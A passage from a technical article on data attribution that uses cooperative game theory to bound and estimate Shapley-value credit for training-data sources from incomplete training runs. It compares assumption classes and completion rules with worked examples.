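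With four sources, a(k) can be at most 0, D/3, 2D/3 and D, which average to D/2. In the superadditive game that most favours source i, the values are 0, D, D and D, which average to 3D/4. Supermodularity rules out that game because source i's first partner adds the whole surplus and later partners add none.

The smallest supermodular score is again v(i), so supermodular and positive extensions have the same interval. Positive games reach both ends, the upper by putting all of D on a pair that includes i and the lower by putting it on a coalition without i. Many supermodular games are not positive. For example, if three sources are worth 0 alone, 0.4 in any pair and 1 together, the game is supermodular, but the dividend of the three together is 1 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.2. Each source's Shapley value is 1/3, the same as in the positive game that assigns the whole surplus to N. In general, supermodular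 and positive games produce the same splits of D, which are all those in which no source gets more than half. Setting the dividends of the pairs is enough to produce any of them with a positive game.

| Source | Monotone | Superadditive | Supermodular or positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Faroese instructions | 0.113 to 0.454 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| 2, Faroese news | 0.038 to 0.342 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
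| 3, English instructions | 0.017 to 0.321 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 4, programming exercises | 0 to 0.304 | 0 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.10 |

Supermodularity narrows the interval for a source's credit because fewer of the extreme coalition values can occur together. The range of each coalition's value stays the same as under superadditivity. According to *Positivity and convexity*, Masuya and Inuiguchi showed that positive extensions have the same lower and upper games as superadditive ones, and the set of supermodular extensions contains the positive ones and is contained in the superadditive ones.

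These formulas also give a test for ranking two sources. Under supermodularity, the missing runs can shift the difference between two scores by at most D/2 from the difference between the solo values. Under superadditivity, they can shift it by at most (n − 2)D/(n − 1). This is because, in the formula for the difference, the empty coalition contributes no surplus and each of the other n − 2 sizes contributes at most D. In the example, these limits are 0.10 and 0.133. Source 1's solo value exceeds source 2's by 0.15, so source 1 has the higher score under either assumption, even though the two superadditive intervals meet at 0.25. The solo values of sources 2 and 3 differ by only 0.05, so either source could have the higher score.

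Positivity can become useful once the developer has more runs. Suppose again that there are three sources, with solo values of 0 and a full-run value of 1, and that sources 1 and 2 together are worth 0.4, as are sources 1 and 3. The only missing value is x, the value of sources 2 and 3 together, and source 1's score is (1.4 − x)/3. Supermodularity allows x to range from 0 to 0.6, so the score lies between 0.267 and 0.467. Positivity requires the dividend of all three sources together, 1 − 0.8 − x, to be non-negative, so x is at most 0.2 and the score is at least 0.4.

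Černý and Grabisch (2023), in *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, studied games in which only the coalitions that include one particular player are known, which is half of all coalitions. A developer who never trains without the main web crawl would be in this position. If the crawl's solo value is zero, its interval is the same under positivity as under monotonicity. For the other players, positivity gives a lower upper bound.

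### An error about supermodular games

Černý's 2022 preprint on approximating solution concepts gives a different result for supermodular games, which it calls convex. Its Theorem 18 states that under minimal information their Shapley values can be any *imputation*, an efficient split that gives each player at least its solo value. If that were true, the developer would learn nothing from supermodularity beyond what D and the solo values already show. In the Faroese example, source 1 could then get the whole surplus and score 0.45, instead of at most 0.35.

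This is impossible. Source i's marginal contribution to the empty coalition is v(i), whatever the missing values are. Its contribution to any other coalition is at most v(i) + D. Its average contribution over the n coalition sizes is therefore at most v(i) + (1 − 1/n)D, which is less than v(i) + D whenever there is a surplus. This argument uses only superadditivity, so it also refutes the theorem's third part, which makes a similar claim for superadditive games.

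The mistake comes from the games the proof uses. For each player k, the preprint defines a game in which every coalition of two or more has surplus D if it includes k and surplus 0 otherwise. This is the superadditive game that most favours k. Lemma 12 declares it convex, with the proof given as immediate from the definition. Convexity would require

v({k,1}) + v({k,2}) ≤ v({k,1,2}) + v({k})

for two other players, 1 and 2. The left side contains the surplus twice and the right side contains it once, while the solo values on the two sides are equal. The inequality therefore fails whenever D is positive.

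The preprint then calculates that player k adds v(k) + D to every coalition and that each other player adds only its solo value. But player k adds just v(k) to the empty coalition, and any other player j adds v(j) + D when it joins k alone. With these corrections, player k's Shapley value is v(k) + (1 − 1/n)D, and every other player j gets v(j) + D/[n(n − 1)]. Černý also suggests that some superadditive games have Shapley values outside the imputations, but this is impossible because every marginal contribution in such a game is at least the player's solo value.

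For the Shapley value, supermodularity alone gives the whole improvement over the imputations that positivity gives. The preprint's formula for positive games is correct, and the D/2 limit follows from it in one line. But the preprint concludes only that positivity excludes some imputations, which suggests that positivity achieves something supermodularity does not. Černý and Grabisch repeat this in general terms, writing that only positive extensions improve on the imputations for most standard solution concepts.

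It is unclear whether a later version of the preprint, retitled *Bounds on solution concepts of incomplete cooperative games*, corrects the theorem. Černý's list of publications includes neither title.

The same preprint correctly states that another assumption, 1-convexity, gives no bounds. *1-convex extensions of partially defined cooperative games and the average value* (Bok and Černý, 2021) defines 1-convexity by two conditions. A coalition may be worth at most v(N) minus the leave-one-out differences of the sources outside it, and the leave-one-out differences of all sources must add up to at least v(N). For coalitions of two to n − 2 sources, this sets an upper limit but no lower one. With four or more sources, i's score can therefore be arbitrarily low if a coalition that includes i has a low enough value, or arbitrarily high if a coalition that excludes i does.

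### A behaviour that needs two sources

Now suppose that the developer has no Faroese instructions. Source 1 is Faroese news, source 2 is English instructions, and sources 3 and 4 are programming exercises and maths problems. The model follows Faroese instructions if and only if its training data includes both source 1 and source 2. All four solo values are 0, the full-run value is 1, and D = 1.

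For every source, the superadditive interval is 0 to 0.75, and the supermodular and positive intervals are both 0 to 0.5. The four sources have identical intervals because the five runs do not distinguish between them. The actual game has a single dividend of 1, which belongs to sources 1 and 2 together, so the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Source 1 adds 1 whenever it arrives after source 2, which happens in half of all arrival orders.

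The true scores lie at the ends of the narrower interval, with sources 1 and 2 at the top and sources 3 and 4 at the bottom. The midpoint, 0.25, would be wrong for all four. If the developer can justify supermodularity, the five runs show that no source deserves more than half of the credit, but they don't show which sources deserve any.

That conclusion depends on there being no substitutes among the sources. Suppose sources 3 and 4 were replaced with two more sets of English instructions, and any one of the three sets was enough to complete the Faroese news. The five runs would give the same results as before. But source 1 now produces the whole gain unless it arrives first, so its score is 0.75, and the three instruction sets get 1/12 each. Source 1's score lies outside the interval of 0 to 0.5 because this game is superadditive but not supermodular: the second instruction set adds nothing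 after the first. This is a realistic risk, since instruction datasets are often similar enough to substitute for one another.

The wider interval is safer here, and it does not require superadditivity. When all the solo values are zero, monotonicity alone gives the same interval of 0 to 0.75. Superadditivity fails when a metric has a maximum and two separate groups of sources can each reach it on their own, since together they cannot score twice as much.

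## Bounds when sources overlap

In the sycophancy example, the solo values add up to more than the full-run value, with an overlap O of 0.25. The simplest explanation is that the sources partly duplicate one another, so forum advice adds less sycophancy once the model has learned to agree from role-play dialogues. A developer who accepts this explanation can reuse the formulas for reinforcing sources with the signs changed.

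Multiplying every value of a subadditive game by −1 gives a superadditive game with a surplus of O. Its Shapley values are the original ones times −1, so they lie between −v(i) and −v(i) + (1 − 1/n)O. Changing the signs back gives the interval for a subadditive game with three or more sources:

v(i) − (1 − 1/n)O to v(i)

The same step turns a submodular game into a supermodular one, so the submodular interval is

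v(i) − O/2 to v(i)

The solo value is now the upper bound instead of the lower bound, because a source contributes most when there are no other sources for it to overlap with.

If all of O comes from overlaps between a source and one partner at a time, the source loses O/2. This corresponds to the D/2 case in Černý's formula for positive games.

The lower end of the subadditive range is reached only in a more unusual game. Adding any one of the other sources would have to cut the contribution of source 1, the role-play dialogues, from 0.30 to 0.05, and adding further sources would have to leave it there. This could happen if each of the other sources taught the model to keep role-play separate from ordinary questions, and learning this from one source was enough.

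### Adding monotonicity

A lemma in *Statistical Cost Sharing* (Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii, 2017) states that a source's average marginal contribution in a submodular game never rises with the size of the coalition it joins. The largest of the n terms in the Shapley value is therefore the solo value, and the smallest is the leave-one-out difference.

The overlap also limits how fast the terms can fall. By the straight-line argument for supermodular games, a coalition of source i and s others has an average overlap of at most sO/(n − 1). Joining s others therefore costs source i at most that much on average, so m_i(s) is at least v(i) − sO/(n − 1). If the game is also monotone, no term can be negative. This gives a lower end for monotone submodular games:

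φ_i ≥ the average over s = 0, …, n − 1 of max(0, v(i) − sO/(n − 1))

For source 3, forum advice, the four terms are 0.20, 0.117, 0.033 and 0 (instead of −0.05), which average 0.0875. The table compares the results with those under weaker assumptions. The lower ends for monotone subadditive games come from searching for the extreme game, as the two linear programs per source do.

| Source | Subadditive | Monotone subadditive | Submodular | Monotone submodular |
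|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, role-play dialogues | 0.1125 to 0.30 | 0.129 to 0.30 | 0.175 to 0.30 | 0.175 to 0.30 |
| 2, customer-service transcripts | 0.0625 to 0.25 | 0.079 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 3, forum advice | 0.0125 to 0.20 | 0.058 to 0.20 | 0.075 to 0.20 | 0.0875 to 0.20 |
| 4, maths problems | −0.0875 to 0.10 | 0.025 to 0.10 | −0.025 to 0.10 | 0.029 to 0.10 |

With monotonicity alone, the interval for source 1 was 0.104 to 0.358, so adding submodularity halves its width. The four lower ends in the last column add up to 0.417, so about 70 per cent of the 0.60 credit is already assigned to specific sources. How the remaining 0.183 is divided depends on the missing runs.

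In the running example, some monotone submodular game reaches each of the four lower ends. In general, though, the formula can give a lower end that is too low. Suppose three sources are copies of each other, each worth 0.30 on its own, two other sources are worth nothing, and the full run is also worth 0.30. Only one monotone submodular game fits these numbers, and it gives each copy 0.10, while the formula gives 0.09.

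The upper end can also be too high. In a monotone game, source i can score its full solo value only if v(N) is at least v(i) + v(j) for every other source j. If v(N) were smaller, a full score for i would make the other sources together worth less than the best of them alone. In the running example, the two largest solo values sum to 0.55, which is below v(N) = 0.60, so each of the four sources can reach its upper end.

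### Which sources the intervals can rank

Under monotone submodularity, the maths problems score at most 0.10, while the role-play dialogues score at least 0.175 and the customer-service transcripts at least 0.125. The maths problems therefore rank below both, which settles two of the six pairwise comparisons. Subadditivity alone settles only the comparison with the role-play dialogues, since the transcripts could then score as little as 0.0625.

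The intervals for forum advice and maths problems share only the range from 0.0875 to 0.10. Bounding the difference directly shows that the maths problems could be ahead by at most 0.008, which happens if they overlap with nothing while forum advice overlaps heavily with sources 1 and 2. A developer deciding which source to filter would probably treat forum advice as the larger contributor, or at worst an equal one.

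The order of the top three sources is still undetermined. Their solo values are within 0.10 of each other, and under submodularity, the missing runs could move the difference between two sources' scores by up to O/2 = 0.125 from the difference between their solo values.

A bound on the game's *curvature*, a measure used by Balkanski and colleagues, would settle two more comparisons. A monotone submodular game has curvature κ if every source adds at least (1 − κ) times its solo value when it joins all the others. Suppose the developer is confident that each source keeps at least half its solo effect in the full mix, so that κ = 0.5. Then no term in the average can fall below half the solo value, so the lower ends rise to 0.204, 0.167, 0.129 and 0.0625. The dialogues now rank above forum advice, and forum advice above the maths problems.

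### Limits on each missing coalition

These intervals use only solo runs and the full run. If the developer has other runs too, the first step is to bound the value of each missing coalition. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest and largest values a coalition can take under a ladder of assumptions, each defining a class of games, as a step towards choosing which runs to add. If the games are also monotone, each class after the first contains the one below it.

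| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Two disjoint coalitions together are worth at most the sum of their values | Two sources worth 0.30 each alone and 0.20 together |
| Monotone subadditive | In addition, no source lowers the value | Three sources: any one or two are worth 0.30, all three 0.60 |
| Fractionally subadditive (XOS) | The value is the largest of several additive scores | Three sources: any one or two are worth 0.30, all three 0.45 |
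| Sums of saturating curves (SCMM) | Several additive totals each pass through a curve that flattens out; the value is the sum of the results, plus an additive term | Sources that mix law and medicine, with learning about each subject levelling off separately |
| Concave additive | One additive total passes through one such curve | Slices of one web crawl, of different sizes |
| Symmetric submodular | The value depends only on the number of sources, with diminishing returns | Equal random slices of one web crawl |

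Submodular games come between the third class and the fourth. The XOS example is not submodular, because the second source adds nothing and the third adds 0.15.

For subadditive games, the limits are those that Masuya and Inuiguchi found for superadditive ones, with the signs changed:

upper(S) = the smallest total v(S₁) + … + v(S_k) over all ways of dividing S into known coalitions

lower(S) = the largest v(T) − upper(T∖S) over all known coalitions T that contain S

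With only the solo runs and the full run, upper(S) is the sum of the members' solo values and lower(S) is that sum minus O. Sources 1 and 4 together are worth between 0.15 and 0.40.

Monotonicity loosens the rule about which known coalitions can serve as an upper limit. They no longer have to divide S exactly. They may overlap, and they may include sources outside S, as long as they cover it:

upper(S) = the smallest total v(S₁) + … + v(S_k) over all known coalitions that together cover S

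lower(S) = the larger of two numbers: the highest known value of any coalition inside S, and the largest v(T) − upper(T∖S) over all known coalitions T that contain S

Sources 1 and 4 together must now be worth at least 0.30, since source 1 alone is worth that much. The solo values of sources 1, 2 and 4 sum to 0.65, but the full run includes all three and is worth only 0.60, so their upper limit falls to 0.60. Černý and colleagues prove that this upper limit is tight, meaning that some monotone subadditive game reaches it. They prove that the lower limit is valid, but not that it is tight.

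The total uncertainty is the sum of the gaps between the upper and lower limits over all missing coalitions. In the running example, subadditivity leaves a gap of 0.25 for each of the ten missing coalitions, or 2.5 in all. Monotonicity reduces the total to 1.75.

The reduction can be far larger. In their extreme case, each source alone is worth 1 and so is the full run, as with n copies of one dataset. If the game is monotone, every coalition must be worth exactly 1, so the total uncertainty is zero, even without the assumption about overlap. Subadditivity alone allows a coalition of s sources to be worth anything from s − n + 1 to s. This gap of n − 1 applies to each of the 2^n − n − 2 missing coalitions, so the total uncertainty is 30 for four sources and 9,108 for ten. When a single source matches the full run, the first question for a developer is therefore whether any source could lower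 the behaviour.

For an XOS game, known coalitions can also count in part. The developer gives each one a weight so that every source in S has a total weight of at least 1:

upper(S) = the smallest total α₁v(T₁) + … + α_k v(T_k) over all such weightings of known coalitions

Suppose that any one or any two of four sources are worth 0.30, all four are worth 0.60, and nobody has trained on three. A pair and a single source cover three sources, and their values sum to 0.60, which is the lowest upper limit that monotone subadditivity gives. The three pairs among those sources, each given a weight of one half, also cover every source once, and their weighted values sum to only 0.45. The paper uses a scaled version of this example, but prints a gap twice as large as the example gives. Under minimal information the weights don't help, because mixing solo runs with the full run gives a weighted average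 of the two totals, which is never less than the smaller one. The paper derives no separate lower limit for this class, but suggests putting the new upper limit into the subadditive formula.

The paper gives no limits specific to submodular games. With minimal information these limits match the subadditive ones, but with more runs they can be stricter. According to *Positivity and convexity in incomplete cooperative games*, superadditive and convex extensions do not in general have the same lower game, and changing signs gives the corresponding result for the upper limits here. For example, suppose source 1 alone is worth 0.30, sources 1 and 2 together 0.45, and sources 1 and 3 together 0.40. Subadditivity allows all three together to be worth 0.65, but submodularity allows at most 0.45 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.55.

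### Which assumption suits training data

The narrowest class, in which a coalition's value depends only on the number of sources in it, is no use for dividing credit. All sources in such a game have the same Shapley value, v(N)/n, so the developer needs no bounds. The running example isn't in this class, because its sources have different solo values.

For training data, a concave additive game means that the sources contain the same kind of text and only the total amount matters. If the four sources had 21,000, 16,000, 12,000 and 5,000 examples, the five runs would be points on one curve of value against the number of examples, and the curve would have to flatten as it rose. Sources 1 and 2 together have 37,000 examples. At that size, the straight line from source 1's point to the full run's point gives a lower limit of 0.445 on the pair's value, and extending the line through the points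 for sources 2 and 1 gives an upper limit of 0.46. Subadditivity alone allowed values from 0.30 to 0.55. With limits this narrow on every coalition, source 1's score lies between about 0.22 and 0.23.

That precision depends on treating a maths problem and a role-play dialogue as interchangeable. This assumption would be reasonable for four shards of one crawl, but it isn't for these four sources. Sums of saturating curves are more realistic for mixed sources because each subject can level off separately, but Černý and colleagues give bounds only for the two special cases listed below these sums in the table.

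An XOS game would suit a model that learns several habits but displays only the strongest. In the example with four sources, each source might add 0.30 to a habit of its own and 0.15 to a habit that all four share. The shared habit becomes the strongest once three sources are present. A model that settles into one persona could conceivably behave this way, but a developer would need some evidence that it does before relying on the weights.

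Submodularity has the most direct justification, which comes from *coverage functions*. Balkanski and colleagues call these the canonical example of submodular functions. A coverage function values a coalition by the number of distinct items its sources contain. If web crawls matter only for the distinct pages they supply, their values form a coverage game, which is also monotone. The Shapley value then divides the credit for each page equally among the crawls that contain it. If two crawls have 300 and 250 pages, with 100 in common, they get credit for 250 and 200 pages. A developer could compute this from the page lists without training a model.

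In coverage games, solo runs can also provide information that is missing from random coalitions. Balkanski and colleagues proved that a moderate number of uniformly random coalitions may not determine the Shapley values of a coverage game even to within a constant factor. Suppose half of the sources are copies of a small dataset worth 1, and the other half are copies of a large one worth 100. Nearly every random coalition includes members of both halves and is worth 101, so we can't tell from these runs which half is which, although their Shapley values differ by a factor of 100. A solo run on any source would show which dataset it copies, because its value would be either 1 or 100.

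The case for submodularity weakens when a behaviour appears only after a certain amount of training. The first source added may then have no effect and the second may push the model over the threshold, even if both contain the same kind of text. Whether real models show the diminishing returns that submodularity requires has to be measured. In the sycophancy example, submodularity is plausible for the three conversational sources, but both submodularity and monotonicity are doubtful for the maths problems. The table's subadditive column is safer to quote for source 4 because it allows for a negative score.

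### Paying for data that overlaps

When the Shapley value divides blame or cost, an upper bound equal to the solo value is reassuring. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of phone apps that share one reading of the GPS sensor. If the division satisfies a condition called the *core*, no app or group of apps is blamed for more battery use than it would cause without the others. The Shapley value always meets this condition in a submodular game. The owners of the role-play dialogues could likewise be sure of getting no more than 30 points of the blame for the model's sycophancy.

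The same inequality works against the owner when the purpose is payment. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied hospitals and firms that pool data and receive a trained model instead of money. Because the parties might not agree on a common test set, they valued data by *information gain*, the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. Information gain is monotone, since more data never increases that uncertainty on average. It is also submodular if the parties' data are independent of one another once the parameters are fixed, because a new dataset cannot reveal again what earlier data have already revealed.

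The independence condition matters because some sources, such as an enciphered text and its key, violate it. Each is uninformative alone, but together they may be very informative. Even when information is submodular, a behaviour may not be. In two of their sets of experiments, a party received a model with more information but worse predictions than the one it could train alone around 15 per cent of the time.

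Sim and colleagues show that under submodularity a party's Shapley value is at most its solo value, and that this can undermine cooperation. For example, if two parties have data worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, their Shapley values are 5 and 3. A model can be copied, so the first party can receive the full model, worth 8. If rewards are proportional to Shapley values, the second party then receives a model worth 8 × 3/5 = 4.8. It could have trained one worth 5 alone, so it has no reason to join.

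Their remedy is to flatten the proportions by giving party i a model worth (φ_i/φ*)^ρ × v(N), where φ* is the largest Shapley value and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1 the rewards are proportional, and with ρ = 0 everyone gets the full model. In the example, any ρ up to about 0.92 gives the second party at least 5. Some collaborations don't need this adjustment. In one experiment with synthetic data, one party's examples spanned the whole range of an input and the other two parties' examples each covered half of it. The Shapley values were 34.57, 29.24 and 30.78, and even proportional rewards gave every party a better model than it could train alone.

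Flattening relies on copying models, so it can't be used when owners are paid in money. If a buyer has 8 to spend on the same two datasets and pays by Shapley value, the owners get 5 and 3, less than each dataset is worth alone. Whether they accept depends on their cost of supplying the data and what another buyer would offer. After the solo runs, the buyer knows the most it could owe each owner under submodularity.

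Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied contributors who choose whether to take part. They consider a monotone submodular value natural for platforms that collect content or data, because a newcomer adds less to a platform that already has a lot of similar material. They found a case where dividing a fixed budget in proportion to the Shapley values of those who join leaves no stable outcome in pure strategies, so whoever is taking part, someone would gain by joining or leaving. This can happen even when each contributor's costs are a small fraction of the budget.

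Paying by leave-one-out difference avoids the problem. If each contributor's cost is below the budget, at least one stable outcome exists. If the costs are small compared with the budget, every stable outcome also achieves at least roughly half of the best value the budget could buy. But when sources overlap, this rule leaves part of the budget unspent. In the example, the two owners would get 3 and 1 out of 8.

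## Filling in the missing runs to get one score per source

A developer who has to pay data owners, or decide which source to filter first, needs one number per source instead of an interval. In the running example, the developer has to fill in the ten missing values to get these numbers. Game theorists have proposed several rules for this, and most give the same scores when only the solo runs and the full run are available.

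The rules are easy to compare using the bracketed differences in the size-by-size form of the Shapley value. Each difference compares the coalitions of k sources that include source i with those that don't, and we call it the source's gap at size k. The source's score is the average of v(N) and its n − 1 gaps. For the role-play dialogues, the gap at size 1 is 0.117, and the gaps at sizes 2 and 3 are unknown.

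### Gaps that vanish and gaps that persist

Willson's rule, the *reduced Shapley value*, applies only when, for each coalition size, the developer knows the values of either all the coalitions or none of them. It sets every missing gap to zero, which is equivalent to giving all the missing coalitions of a given size the same value, whatever that value is. This leaves only the known part of the score, which is 0.179 for the role-play dialogues.

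According to a review of *A value for partially defined cooperative games*, Willson proved that this is the only linear, symmetric and monotone rule. Linear means that scores scale with the metric and add up across metrics. Symmetric means that relabelling the sources only relabels their scores. Monotone means that if all of a source's marginal contributions, measured from one known size to the next, are at least as large in one game as in another, its score is also at least as large.

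Housman argues against the monotonicity axiom with two games. In the first, each source alone is worth 1 and the full run is worth 2. In the second, source 1 alone is worth 1, the other sources alone are worth nothing, and the full run is worth 1. In both games source 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, and the full run is worth 1 more than any other source alone. Willson's rule therefore has to give source 1 the same score in both, which is 0.5 when there are four sources. But in the second game source 1 alone produced the whole effect, and half the credit still goes to three sources that had no effect on their own.

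Willson's rule also gives different scores if the developer subtracts the solo values before applying it and adds them back afterwards. After the subtraction, the full run has a value of −0.25 and each source alone has a value of zero, so each source ends up 0.0625 below its solo value. The role-play dialogues then score 0.2375 instead of 0.179. Housman calls a rule *formulation independent* if it gives the same scores either way, and considers this property more important than monotonicity.

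Housman also proved that every linear and symmetric rule whose scores sum to v(N) multiplies the gap at each known size by a fixed weight. With only solo runs and the full run, there is one weight to choose, β:

score of i = (1/n) × [ v(N) + β × (gap at size 1) ]

| Weight β | Rule | Scores of sources 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Equal split | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
| 1 | Willson's reduced Shapley value | 0.179, 0.163, 0.146, 0.113 |
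| 3 | Housman's normalized Shapley value | 0.2375, 0.1875, 0.1375, 0.0375 |

The minimum-norm solution also gives the equal split in this example. Formulation independence requires β = n − 1, which amounts to assuming that the gap is as large at every size as in the solo runs. The score then simplifies to v(i) + D/n. This rule, called *equal surplus division*, gives each source its solo value and divides the surplus, or the overlap, equally among all the sources. Namekata and Driessen, in *Reduced game property of the egalitarian non-k-averaged contribution value*, study a family of rules that first pay each player according to the coalitions of one chosen size and then divide the remainder equally. Equal surplus division is the case of size one.

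In the running example, Willson's rule also has the defect of giving the maths problems 0.113, more than their solo value of 0.10. No subadditive game can therefore have these Shapley values. The scores from equal surplus division all lie within the monotone submodular intervals.

### Four other routes to equal surplus division

*The value in games with restricted cooperation* (Calvo and Gutiérrez-López, 2015) defines a rule, now known as the R-value, that works with any list of known coalitions. The rule sets the dividend of every other coalition to zero, calculates the remaining dividends from the known values, and splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. When only the solo runs and the full run are known, each source's own dividend is v(i) and the grand coalition's dividend is D, so the source's score is v(i) + D/n.

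One of the axioms behind the R-value, *fairness*, says that adding or removing one coalition changes the scores of all its members by the same amount. If the developer has the solo runs and then adds the full run, fairness requires every score to move equally, and since the scores must sum to v(N), each moves by D/n. Calvo and Gutiérrez-López also explain why they did not average marginal contributions over the arrival orders that the known coalitions allow. With three or more sources, solo runs and a full run allow no such order, because every order includes a two-source coalition and no model has been trained on one.

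Černý's *uniform-dividend value*, or UD-value, spreads the unexplained part evenly instead of assigning it all to the grand coalition. The *closure* of a coalition is the overlap of the known coalitions that contain it. Two coalitions with the same closure affect the same known values, so we cannot distinguish them using the runs, and the rule gives them equal dividends. In the running example, all eleven coalitions of two or more sources have the grand coalition as their closure, so each gets a dividend of −0.25/11 ≈ −0.023. Each source belongs to three pairs, three triples and the grand coalition, so its share is (3/2 + 3/3 + 1/4) × (−0.25/11) = −0.0625, which is D/4 again.

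The UD-value satisfies versions of the four Shapley axioms, in which the null-player and symmetry conditions apply only to games that already have the even pattern of dividends. A fifth axiom requires the scores to depend only on the known values.

Bok and Černý average over 1-convex extensions, the class that gave no bounds on the Shapley value. They assume that D is not negative. The set of these extensions has n corners, each with one source that brings the whole surplus to every missing coalition it joins. Averaging the corners gives a missing coalition of s sources a surplus of sD/n. Source i then adds v(i) to the empty coalition, v(i) + 2D/n to a coalition of one other source, and v(i) + D/n to any larger coalition. These contributions average to v(i) + D/n. Bok and Černý note that Masuya and Inuiguchi had found the same value by averaging over superadditive extensions. When sources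 overlap, as in the running example, a developer can change the signs, take the average and change them back.

Three axioms characterise this value: the scores sum to v(N), sources with equal solo values get equal scores, and setting aside the solo values first doesn't change the result. There is no null-player axiom for sources with zero solo value. Such a source gets D/n, on the grounds that nobody can be sure it has no worth in larger coalitions.

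The τ-value is another way to divide v(N), and averaging it over the corners also gives equal surplus division. Bok and Černý report this average as the one exception to the agreement among their averages. They state that it gives every source v(N)/n and reject that result as unreasonable, but their formula comes from an error in the sum. At each corner, the τ-value equals the leave-one-out differences. Source j's difference is v(j) + D at the corner that favours j and v(j) at each of the other n − 1 corners, so its average is v(j) + D/n.

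Least-squares regression, which is motivated by fit rather than by axioms, chooses the scores whose sums are closest to the known values. If the scores must sum to v(N), the only remaining errors are the differences between scores and solo values. The sum of their squares is smallest when the differences are all equal, so each score is again v(i) + D/n. If the developer instead treats the full run as one more observation with the same weight as a solo run, the shift is D/(n + 1). The scores become 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 0.65 rather than to v(N) = 0.60.

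The agreement has a simple cause. After the developer sets aside the solo values, nothing in the data distinguishes one source from another. A rule that treats indistinguishable sources alike has to divide D equally, however it fills in the coalitions. The completed games themselves differ a good deal:

| Rule | Value of a missing coalition | Sources 1 and 4 together | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-value | Sum of the solo values | 0.40 | Equal surplus division |
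| UD-value | The same sum, plus D/11 for every coalition of two or more inside it, itself included | 0.377 | Equal surplus division |
| 1-convex average | The same sum, plus D/4 for each member | 0.275 | Equal surplus division |
| Regression | Sum of the fitted scores | 0.275 | Equal surplus division |
| Willson's rule | The same for all coalitions of one size | Any value | Willson's |
| IC-value | Value of its closure, here the full run | 0.60 | Willson's |

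The IC-value, which Černý takes from Béal and colleagues, gives a missing coalition the value of its closure. With only the solo runs and the full run, every pair and triple is therefore worth 0.60, and all the missing gaps are zero, as in Willson's rule.

Some of these values conflict with assumptions the developer may want to make. A value of 0.275 for sources 1 and 4 together violates monotonicity because source 1 alone has a value of 0.30, and a value of 0.60 violates subadditivity because it exceeds the sum of their solo values. The R-value assigns 0.75 to sources 1, 2 and 3 together, so adding the maths problems would have to lower agreement by 15 points, a drop nobody has observed.

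### What the full run contributes

Under equal surplus division, the difference between any two sources' scores equals the difference between their solo values. The role-play dialogues score 0.05 more than the customer-service transcripts because their solo value is 0.05 higher. The full run determines the sum of the scores, so a different result from that run would raise or lower all four by the same amount.

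Every positive β in Housman's formula ranks the sources by their solo values, so this limitation also applies to Willson's rule. With five runs, a linear and symmetric rule can only keep the solo ranking, reverse it or give every source the same score, so it cannot show that the source with the second-best solo value is the most important one in the mix. A developer who wants only the ranking could skip the full run.

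The surplus or overlap gives some information about the total interaction among sources, and the bounds use it. A completion rule divides the overlap, O, as if every source had contributed to it equally.

The same problem occurs when sources reinforce one another. In the Faroese example with a surplus of 0.20, equal surplus division gives the programming exercises 0.05, although they had no effect alone and may have had none in the mix. In the example where the model needed both Faroese news and English instructions, equal surplus division gives all four sources 0.25, the same midpoint that was wrong for each of them.

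### A behaviour that either of two sources can teach

Suppose a developer wants to know why a model opens its answers with a compliment. The baseline model never does this. Sources 1 and 2 are collections of customer-service transcripts, and training on either one makes the model do it in 90 per cent of its answers. Sources 3 and 4 are maths problems and programming exercises, which have no effect. The full run also gives 90 per cent.

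The solo values are 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, and D = 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9. Equal surplus division takes 0.225 from each source:

| Source | True Shapley value | Equal surplus division | Willson's rule | Monotone submodular bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first set of transcripts | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 2, second set of transcripts | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.375 | 0.45 |
| 3, maths problems | 0 | −0.225 | 0.075 | 0 |
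| 4, programming exercises | 0 | −0.225 | 0.075 | 0 |

From the negative scores, a developer would conclude that maths problems and programming exercises suppress the compliments. The developer might then add more of both to reduce the compliments, which would have no effect. The mistake arises because an overlap between two of the sources lowers the scores of all four.

The five runs contain enough information to avoid this error. If the game is monotone, any coalition that includes source 1 or source 2 is worth exactly 0.9. The only other missing coalition is sources 3 and 4 together. Each is worth nothing alone, so under subadditivity the pair is worth nothing too. Every coalition's value is then known, and the bounds shrink to the true scores. If the developer assumes only monotonicity, sources 3 and 4 each score between 0 and 0.075, and sources 1 and 2 each score between 0.375 and 0.45.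 Equal surplus division gives all four sources scores outside these intervals.

The completed games also give some pairs of sources rates above 1, which is impossible. Under the R-value, sources 1 and 2 together have a value of 1.8, which would mean compliments in 180 per cent of answers. The UD-value gives 1.72 for the same pair, and regression gives 1.35. Looking at the implied values of a few pairs is a quick way to test any completion rule.

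Willson's rule does better here because overlap makes the gaps shrink. Source 1's true gaps are 0.6 at size 1, 0.3 at size 2 and 0 at size 3. Willson's rule replaces the last two with 0, while equal surplus division replaces them with 0.6. In a game with no interactions, the gaps don't shrink and equal surplus division is exactly right. The axioms don't determine how much the sources interact, so choosing between the rules means guessing.

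Forbidding negative scores corrects the regression in this example, giving 0.45, 0.45, 0 and 0, but it can erase small contributions in others. Suppose sources 3 and 4 each add 5 percentage points regardless of which other sources are included, so that the full run reaches 100 per cent. The true scores are then 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, but the restricted regression gives 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, even though the solo runs had measured the contributions of sources 3 and 4.

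### Where the rules part

With more runs, the rules stop agreeing, sometimes over a single missing value. Černý's three-player example had solo values of 1, two pairs worth 3 and a full run worth 7. Each rule amounts to a different guess at the missing value of sources 1 and 2 together:

| Rule | Sources 1 and 2 together | Score of source 1, and of source 2 | Score of source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
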